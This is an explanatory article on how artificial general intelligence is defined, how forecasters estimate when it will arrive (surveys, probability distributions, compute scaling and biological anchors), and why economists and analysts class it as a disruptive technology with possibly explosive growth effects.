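# Artificial general intelligence as a disruptive technology and the forecasts of when it will arrive

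## What AGI means and what a timeline forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess engine that beats every human player but can do nothing else. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies pursue AGI as a stated goal, and governments, investors and researchers want to know when it will arrive. People in the field call a forecast of that date a timeline. Published timelines range from claims that AGI already exists to dates in the next century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same name for different events.

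The term AGI is older than the present boom. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recounts that a small group of researchers used it for their continued efforts to build thinking machines during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the field was at a low point. One of them, Ben Goertzel, regards the human level as an arbitrary point on a longer scale, and the group fully expected machines to pass it and become superintelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Musser distinguishes generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

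AGI now has many definitions, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a sample of them. The psychologist Gary Marcus requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Another definition requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Years of progress could separate an AI that meets the first definition from one that meets the second.

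### Four ways of defining AGI

OpenAI's charter, its founding statement of aims, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). This definition is attractive because anyone can see whether a machine does a job outside the laboratory. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many of them make up "most". Counting by hours worked, wages paid or number of distinct tasks would give different answers, and the wording doesn't exclude nursing, cooking or bricklaying. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic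 value depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The threshold can therefore move even if the machines don't change, because once software does a job for almost nothing, that job makes up a smaller share of the remaining valuable work.

Small changes in wording matter too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrases OpenAI's definition as covering "all" economically valuable work, which is much harder to meet than "most". OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans" without giving a test for it.

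Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", published by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues in 2023, replaces the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. It separates performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is the range of tasks it can do to a given standard. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They report that the systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a Virtuoso system, but a narrow one. The framework grades systems only on what they can do, regardless of how they do it. *Defining AI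 Agents* (2026) explains that a robot body would make a system more general but is not required for generality.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the ladder has five levels of performance but treats generality as a yes-or-no matter. They propose five degrees of generality as well, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. The objection matters for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A system at the 99th percentile on half of all cognitive tasks and the 20th on the rest would not count as Competent AGI, because that level requires competence at most tasks, but it would still disrupt many professions.

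Psychology supplies another approach. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make that measurable they turn to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from test results and that divides ability into broad domains. They adapt human tests for ten such domains, give each a weight of 10%, and add up the results. A total of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

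| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

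The total score doubled in two years, while the score in one domain stayed at zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes adding up the scores for this reason. An arithmetic average treats abilities as interchangeable, so excellence in one domain can hide a complete absence in another. A system that was perfect in nine domains but could form no lasting memories would score 90%, although few employers would call a person with that impairment 90% capable. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together, so it would give GPT-5 zero, whereas the arithmetic average puts it over halfway to AGI. Neither average is obviously right.

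One clear advantage of the method is that psychologists fixed the list of domains before anyone tested a machine on it, so a company cannot drop the domains where its model does badly. For this reason, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions by how well they could settle a dispute, rates the method highly for breadth. The same paper notes that the AI researchers still chose the weights and adapted the tests, and that covering ten domains is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions.

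Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets the highest bar of the four. He reserves the term for a system with every cognitive capacity that humans have, including the capacity for original discovery. His standard is therefore the best that human minds have achieved, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. He illustrates it with an "Einstein test", which would train a system only on what people knew in the early twentieth century, before general relativity, and see whether it arrives at the theory as Einstein did in 1915. The test covers only one capacity, and checking for every capacity requires a list of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels framework, offers a taxonomy of human cognition for that purpose. It also criticizes existing benchmarks for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

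### The definitions that surveys use

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than "AGI" by name. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second milestone, full automation of labour (FAOL), is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The questionnaire reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to leave out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury.

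HLMI also has an older, weaker meaning. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used it for a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the survey that introduced the stricter definition, warns that the weaker one should by itself lead earlier surveys to give earlier dates. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the older one to results from a survey that used the newer one.

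In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that researchers consistently put a 50% chance of FAOL more than sixty years after a 50% chance of HLMI, although the two are nearly the same event on paper, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. They call this surprising and suspect a framing effect. The questions differ in that respondents consider a series of particular occupations before they reach FAOL, and only the HLMI question asks them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some may also picture physical labour when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may answer about adoption rather than feasibility despite the instructions. Whatever the cause, a gap this large is a reason to check the exact question before repeating any survey date.

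### Capability, deployment and transformation

The last of those explanations, that people treat "could" as "will", applies well beyond surveys. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three events. Capability arrives when a system can first do the work, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps without anyone else knowing. Deployment comes when people use the system in ordinary products and workflows. Transformation begins when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

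Computer scientists mostly forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Forecasters also disagree about how long the economic effects will lag behind the capability. Factories took decades to profit from electricity, which suggests a long lag, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

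Some milestones in the forecasting literature are defined only by a system's capability or only by its consequences. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI", a term Sarma and colleagues trace to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is a system at least as good as the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI", a term from the philanthropic analyst Holden Karnofsky, is AI whose consequences are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A forecast of when one will arrive is little help in predicting the other without a view on how quickly economies change.

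### Reading a forecast as a probability distribution

A useful timeline gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. Müller and Bostrom asked forecasters for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that human-level AI would exist, and later surveys used the same format. The 50% year is the median forecast, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The other two years are the 10th and 90th percentiles, and a wider gap between them means the forecaster is less certain.

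Suppose that at the end of 2026 an imaginary forecaster, with one definition of AGI fixed in advance, writes down the following.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the year's end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 11% | 23% |
| 2030 | 10% | 33% |
| 2031 | 8% | 41% |
| 2032 | 6% | 47% |
| 2033 | 5% | 52% |
| 2034 to 2040 | 3% each year | 73% |
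| 2041 to 2057 | 1% each year | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% altogether | |

The running total passes 10% in 2028, 50% in 2033 (the median) and 90% in 2057. The single most likely year, or mode, is 2029, four years before the median. AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late, so the distribution has a long tail on the right. This forecaster thinks current methods will probably either succeed within a few years or run into an obstacle that takes decades to clear. Each of the near years therefore gets a sizeable share of the probability, while the far years get little individually but a lot in total. The probability in those far years makes the median later without changing the mode.

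Such a forecaster could tell a journalist that 2029 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive while believing there is a 77% chance that it will not arrive by the end of that year. A headline would include only the first claim. An average arrival year would not help, because it does not exist if there is any chance that AGI never arrives.

A forecast also changes as time passes. If 2029 ends without AGI, the forecaster must drop the 23% assigned to the years that have passed and scale the remaining 77% up to 100%. This moves the median four years later, to 2037, even though the forecaster's opinion of the technology has not changed. A timeline that moves later is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. A timeline can move earlier only because of new information or a change of mind.

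Two forecasters with the same median may also want quite different preparations. A second forecaster could share the imaginary forecaster's median of 2033 but give 10th and 90th percentiles of 2031 and 2036. That person would see almost no chance of AGI by the end of 2028, while the table shows a 12% chance. For a government that plans for unlikely emergencies, the 10th percentile may matter more than the median.

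### The "AGI era" of September 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI and thinks people may look back on Astra as the moment it did. He left users to decide for themselves, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, also quotes him as saying "I think we're there." He told reporters that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces.

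Days earlier, Brockman's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Brockman's view was not far from Altman's. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to the company's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI now has nothing to lose by using the word and gets good publicity from it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, also announced that AGI had arrived.

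Brockman's main evidence was Astra's skill at operating a computer as a person would, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. Astra also scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in situations a model has not met before. That is far above the scores Forlini gives for OpenAI's previous best model (7.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (30%). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out much else. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson made the more basic objection that without a stable definition of AGI there is nothing to judge Astra against,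 and that a high score shows only strong performance on that benchmark.

Agüera y Arcas disagrees for the opposite reason. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and people can ask such a model to do an open-ended range of things. If generality is all that counts, he is right, and Astra made no difference to whether AGI exists.

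### Which definitions current models meet

Today's best models plausibly reach the "Competent" level on Google DeepMind's scale. OpenAI reported record results for Astra on biology, chemistry, medical and physics evaluations, and the model can lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return. Such a system would probably outperform a median skilled adult more often than not on self-contained cognitive tasks when given the necessary information. The case is weaker for tasks that depend on learning over weeks, and how many of those belong in "most tasks" is a matter of judgement. Models do not yet appear to reach the "Expert" level, because they outperform nearly all specialists in some fields but make elementary errors in others.

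Current AI does not meet the charter's definition. Much economically valuable work is physical, and models still fall short of good employees in open-ended office work. Someone who counted only work done at a computer, and counted tasks instead of whole jobs, could reasonably argue that AI does meet the definition. Brockman's emphasis on computer use makes most sense as an argument of that kind. Forlini observes that computer-using AI is not yet a mainstream part of most people's work, but this does not refute the argument, because the charter's definition concerns what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

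Current models are also unlikely to reach 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5's 57% is more than a year old, and newer models would surely do better at reasoning and vision. The zero for storing long-term memories is harder to improve. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training keeps what it learns on the job only in external notes and files, and the testers would have to decide whether good notes should count as memory.

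Hassabis's standard is the furthest from being met. Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, which is real research, but the Einstein test requires a system to find the right question as well as the answer. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, focuses on efficiency. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason better.

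## Why AGI is classed as a disruptive technology

People who expect AGI often call it a disruptive technology, whichever definition of AGI they prefer. AGI only partly fits the term's narrow meaning in business theory. Policy analysts use the term more loosely, for any technology that upsets established ways of working across a society. The argument that AGI belongs in this wider class, or even goes beyond it, is mostly about what happens to output and wages when machines can do nearly all the work that people do.

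### The business sense

Joseph Bower and Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School popularised the term "disruptive technology" in a 1995 article, and Christensen built a theory on it in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. He wanted to know why well-run companies lose their markets, and he began by studying makers of computer disk drives, as Christensen, McDonald and colleagues recount in *Disruptive Innovation* (2018). Established firms usually led in selling new kinds of drive that held more data, which their existing customers wanted. Newcomers led when a new kind was small, light and rugged but no better on the measures those customers cared about, and the established firms languished or failed.

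In Christensen's explanation, products often improve faster than customers' needs grow, so some buyers pay for more than they can use. A newcomer offers something worse but cheaper or more convenient. It may sell to those buyers, as discount retailers did, or to people who previously bought nothing, as Sony did with transistor radios for teenagers. The established firm earns more from its demanding customers, so it gives up the bottom of the market with little resistance. The newcomer then improves its product and moves upmarket for better margins, until it threatens the established firm's best business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* describes the managers' dilemma: by listening to customers and investing in the business, they risk ignoring the rival that will displace them.

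Christensen contrasted disruptive innovations with sustaining ones, which improve a product in ways that mainstream customers already value. Even a spectacular advance can be sustaining. The same technology can also be sustaining for one business and disruptive for another. The internet helped mail-order retailers do what they already did, but it undercut shops that could not use it to lower their costs. Christensen and colleagues conclude that "no innovation is inherently disruptive". They also address the complaint that people can recognise disruption only afterwards. In 2004 Christensen and others published predictions for six industries, and they proved correct in four. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

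Michael Horn, writing for the Christensen Institute, applies the theory to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like. He sets four conditions for a disruptive business built on it:

- Its first customers either buy nothing at present or get more than they need from existing products.
- Its product is worse than existing ones on the traditional measures.
- Its product is simpler, more convenient or cheaper, and stays so as it improves.
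- Established firms feel no threat and see no profitable way to serve the new customers.

Early chatbots met the first three conditions fairly well. They gave error-prone but nearly free help to people who would never have hired a tutor or a lawyer. AGI itself fails the second condition by definition, because a system that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work is not an inferior product, though it is what an inferior product would become if it kept improving. The fourth condition also fails, at least in the technology industry. Horn finds that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft use AI largely to improve what they already sell, although he sees some risk to Google's search business.

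AGI fits the theory better if human workers are treated as the established firm. A cheap substitute takes over their simplest tasks, and the workers move to harder, better-paid ones. They can keep doing this only while there are tasks that machines cannot do, just as established firms can keep moving upmarket only while there are more demanding customers to serve. Much of the economic disagreement about AGI is over whether such tasks will run out.

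### The broader sense in policy and forecasting

Technology forecasters dropped most of Christensen's conditions for disruption. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) counts the jet engine, the DVD and the intercontinental missile as disruptive. The report sorts such technologies into six categories, and AGI could belong to several. It would be a "superseder", which makes an existing technology obsolete, and a "catalyst", which changes how quickly other technologies improve. The report adds that disruption can be slow. The internet took almost three decades to open to commercial use, and the personal computer spread only once there were spreadsheets and other software worth buying it for.

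Disruptive technologies range in scale from DVDs to nuclear missiles, so Schuelke-Leech (2018), in *A model for understanding the orders of magnitude of disruptive technologies*, separates two orders of disruption. A first-order disruption stays within one market or industry, as in Christensen's cases. A second-order disruption spreads through many industries and changes institutions, public policies and social relationships. AGI would clearly be second-order. However, according to Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, one characteristic Schuelke-Leech gives for second-order technologies is that they do not drive economy-wide growth by themselves, and may do so only in combination, during the decades-long upswings that economists call Kondratieff waves. Many forecasters expect AGI to be an exception and raise growth on its own.

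Hopster thinks even this account is too narrow, because technology can also unsettle basic concepts, a change that would not appear in any measure of output. The mechanical ventilator forced doctors to reconsider the line between life and death, and AI raises similar questions about agency, personhood and creativity.

### General-purpose technologies and transformative AI

Economists use a more exact term, "general-purpose technology", for technologies with wide effects. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the concept in 1995. People use a general-purpose technology across the economy, and it keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Standard examples are steam power, electricity and the computer. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare and diplomacy but do not fit the definition.

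Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, use this contrast to divide "transformative AI" into grades, because writers had applied the term to very different amounts of change. At every grade the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. The grades differ in how broad and extreme the change is.

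| Grade | Extent of the change | Historical parallel | AI that might cause it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, usually with higher productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language interfaces, automated decision-making |
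| Radically transformative | A break in the basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that do most economically relevant tasks |

None of these grades requires AGI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that a collection of specialised systems could together do most of the work in an economy and so cause the most radical kind of change. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 survey, similarly defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least 50% of economically useful work, whether one system does it or many.

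No single invention is a precedent for the radical grade. Steam power is the nearest candidate, but historians disagree about whether it alone caused the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is more a method for producing a cluster of technologies, including machine vision, language processing and robotics, than a single technology. They also caution that radical change might come without the lesser grades first, which would leave governments with no warning.

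### How AGI would differ from earlier automation

Earlier machines took over some tasks, and displaced workers moved to the remaining ones or to new occupations that the technology created. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why AGI might leave workers with neither option. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are far smaller than the duties in a job description. An economist who teaches a theory, for example, has to recall it, plan the lecture, produce speech, decode students' questions and notice puzzled faces. Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations only recombine existing atomistic tasks. Prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding on an aim, writing, reading and judging the result. A machine that could do every atomistic task could therefore do both current and future jobs. This would not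 follow for a system that could do only most cognitive tasks, which is enough for several definitions of AGI, because displaced workers could still move to the tasks it couldn't do.

A second difference is that companies can copy software. Raising and training a skilled adult takes about two decades, and nobody can duplicate the result. A company trains an AI model once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated that each AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. They assumed software as efficient as the brain and used a central estimate of the brain's computation, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. An estimate at the higher end of the range gives $150,000, and neither figure includes a robot body. They also estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run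 at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. At first, the supply of chips might therefore limit the AI workforce more than its running cost does.

AGI could also do research. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a discovery raises the productivity of every worker and machine that can apply it. The supply of researchers has so far depended on the size and education of the human population. If an economy could add researchers by building computers, higher output would pay for more research, which would raise output again. AGI could speed up AI research too, bringing further advances in AI sooner.

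### The bottleneck calculation

The tasks that are hardest to automate can limit growth across the economy. This idea is central to a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which treats AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the result, growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete, because the remaining tasks are essential and their productivity barely improves. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why services such as live music grow more expensive as manufacturing gets cheaper. It helps explain why growth stayed fairly steady over the past century despite so much automation.

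In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers and 100 equally demanding tasks, and each unit of output requires all the tasks in fixed proportions. If AI takes over 50 tasks at no cost, the 50 displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which then have two workers each, and output doubles. If AI takes over 90, ten workers share each remaining task, and output rises tenfold. In general, when a share *s* of the necessary work becomes free, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its former level. The gain would be smaller if some workers could not learn the remaining tasks or if AI labour were not free.

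This ceiling depends on the fixed proportions, but people can often replace something scarce with more of something plentiful. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do so and is zero when proportions are fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for values between zero and one, and their formula amounts to raising 1/(1 − *s*) to the power 1/(1 − σ). The table gives output as a multiple of its former level.

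| Share of work automated | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 1/3) | More substitution (σ = 1/2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, which would make even the figures in the last column conservative. But those estimates cover capital and labour as a whole, while the calculation depends on the elasticity between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it cannot, which may be much harder to substitute for one another. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of automated work. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise no more than about tenfold, even with full automation.

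How fast the economy grows during a tenfold rise in output depends on how long automation takes. Spread evenly over ten years, the rise means growth of 26% a year; over fifty years, less than 5%. A doubling over twenty years means 3.5% a year, which would be welcome in a rich country but would not amount to a new industrial revolution. Erdil and Besiroglu reserve the term "explosive growth" for years in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%.

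### When the last tasks go

As the automated share approaches 100%, the bottleneck formula gives ever larger numbers and then breaks down. Korinek and Suh designed their model for this situation. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially over time. If human tasks can be unlimitedly complex, machines never become able to do all of them, but if their complexity has an upper limit, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines can do every human task by a definite date.

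Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by making labour less scarce. Investment in new equipment makes labour scarcer again relative to capital, so wages depend on how quickly capital accumulates compared with the pace of automation. If automation gets far enough ahead, an extra worker becomes worth no more to an employer than an extra machine, and wages fall to match, which can happen even while some tasks still require people.

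| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Some always remain, and machines take over a constant fraction in each period | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse |
| Burst of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

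In the simulations, output in the AGI scenarios grows up to about ten times as fast as under business as usual. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the same scenarios, notes that wages collapse before automation is complete in the baseline AGI case. Korinek and Suh took their assumptions of 5 and 20 years from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who gave that range for the arrival of AGI in May 2023. Their work shows what might follow if his forecast is right, and is not evidence for the forecast itself.

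### What separates explosive from modest growth

Erdil and Besiroglu show that full substitution for human labour could produce explosive growth even without new technology. In their simplest model, an economy saves part of its output and spends the savings on AI workers and equipment, which produce more output to save. With a saving rate of 20%, growth passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than about $15,000. That is almost exactly their central estimate of the cost at 2023 prices, so a slightly higher cost would keep growth below 30%. At $150,000 per worker, growth would fall short even with a saving rate of 40%. But they expected hardware prices to halve roughly every two and a half years, which would bring the cost down from $150,000 to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

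Automated research strengthens the case for calling AGI disruptive, because growth can then keep accelerating instead of settling at a high rate. One obstacle is that new ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Using an estimate of this effect from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth would still accelerate if doubling all AI workers and equipment raised output by about 60% or more. With constant returns to scale, doubling them would raise output by 100%, so growth could accelerate even with some shortages of other inputs.

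Shortages of land, minerals and energy could leave no room for growth. Korinek and Suh find that fixed inputs could eventually halt growth while wages still collapsed, which would be the worst combination for workers. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that people who raise this objection rarely calculate the level of output at which these limits would constrain growth. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish where the limits are, and they could take effect after output has grown a hundredfold or soon after it has doubled.

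Wages also depend on where a society chooses to use AI. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and let wages keep rising. Slowing automation would also protect wages, but would mean forgoing some output. Slow adoption would have a similar effect even if nobody planned it, and people who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect adoption to take decades.

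Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. They caution against placing much confidence in this estimate because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Their argument is much stronger for full automation than for partial automation, where the result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured for this purpose.

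They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world. Their main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the techniques of the industrial revolution to itself by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints, and the government eventually repealed the bans. But Britain was trying to keep the technology from its rivals while using it freely at home, so the example is weaker evidence about governments that agreed to restrain their own use of AI.

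## The argument from growing computing power

Korinek and Suh took their dates for AGI from an expert. Other forecasters have tried to calculate a date, and the best-known attempts start from compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system. A forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train an AGI and measures how much the largest training runs use today. The forecaster then projects how fast that amount will grow as companies spend more, chips improve and researchers find better algorithms. The forecast date is the year when the projected compute reaches the amount needed for AGI.

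### Scaling laws

The method relies on a regularity that researchers had documented by 2020. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and loss falls smoothly as training compute rises. In its basic form this scaling law is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *C* is the compute and *L* is the loss. *E* is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. The exponent *b* is small. If it were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor, and a thousand times as much would remove 29%. Steady progress therefore requires multiplying compute repeatedly, which is why forecasters count in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude.

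A company can fit the curve to small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Scores on tests of ability often follow a similar pattern. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated in October 2026), cites OpenAI's finding that performance on 23 coding problems rose predictably with compute over five orders of magnitude. He adds that scaling laws are regularities in data, not laws in the strict sense.

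A scaling law doesn't specify the loss at which a model would count as AGI, or which abilities a model will have at a given loss. It also assumes the developer divides compute sensibly between model size and training data. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, showed that a larger model also needs more data, so a forecast based on model size alone leaves out the compute needed to train on that additional data.

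Since 2024 companies have also used compute for reinforcement learning that rewards models for reasoning their way to correct answers, and to let models reason for longer before answering. According to Todd, this kind of reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute. OpenAI found that its o1 model's accuracy on coding problems rose steadily as its reasoning time grew a hundredfold. Compute still drives progress, but the original scaling law describes only part of its effect.

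### Effective compute

If a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the calculation, each chip can do the work that three did before. Effective compute includes this gain by multiplying the amount of compute by the improvement in efficiency since some reference year.

According to *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Another research team found a roughly threefold gain, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold. Todd multiplies fourfold growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency to get 12-fold growth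 in effective compute each year. Using Epoch AI's fivefold figure for compute would give 15-fold growth.

### From a gap to a date

The time to AGI is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of yearly growth. The gaps in this table are invented.

| Effective compute still needed | Growth of fourfold a year | Growth of 13-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A million times today's | 10 years | 5.4 years |
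| A trillion times today's | 20 years | 10.8 years |

Two forecasters can therefore use the same method, agree that scaling works, and still reach different answers. One who expects a small gap and fast growth gets five years, and one who expects a large gap and slow growth gets twenty.

Fast growth also makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in estimating how much computing power AGI requires. If a forecaster underestimates the requirement by a factor of a thousand, the predicted date is five years too early if computing power grows fourfold a year, but less than three years too early if it grows 13-fold. This helps somewhat because the requirement, unlike the growth rate, cannot be measured.

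### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the most influential forecast of this kind in 2020. She used biology to estimate how much computation would be needed, because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence. For her main estimates, which she called "anchors", she assumed an AI that computes about as much as a brain does. Training it would take more computation the further ahead it had to plan, from seconds to years, because longer tasks need longer practice runs. Her highest anchor was all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She combined the anchors, weighting each by how plausible she found it.

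In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls that the exercise gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She then brought her own median forward to about 2040.

Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) draws on a 2025 review by John Crox and attributes Cotra's error mainly to her growth rate for effective compute. Her figures implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox got 10.7-fold using Epoch AI's data and projections. Over six years, the lower rate multiplies effective compute by about 2,200 and the higher rate by 1.5 million. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

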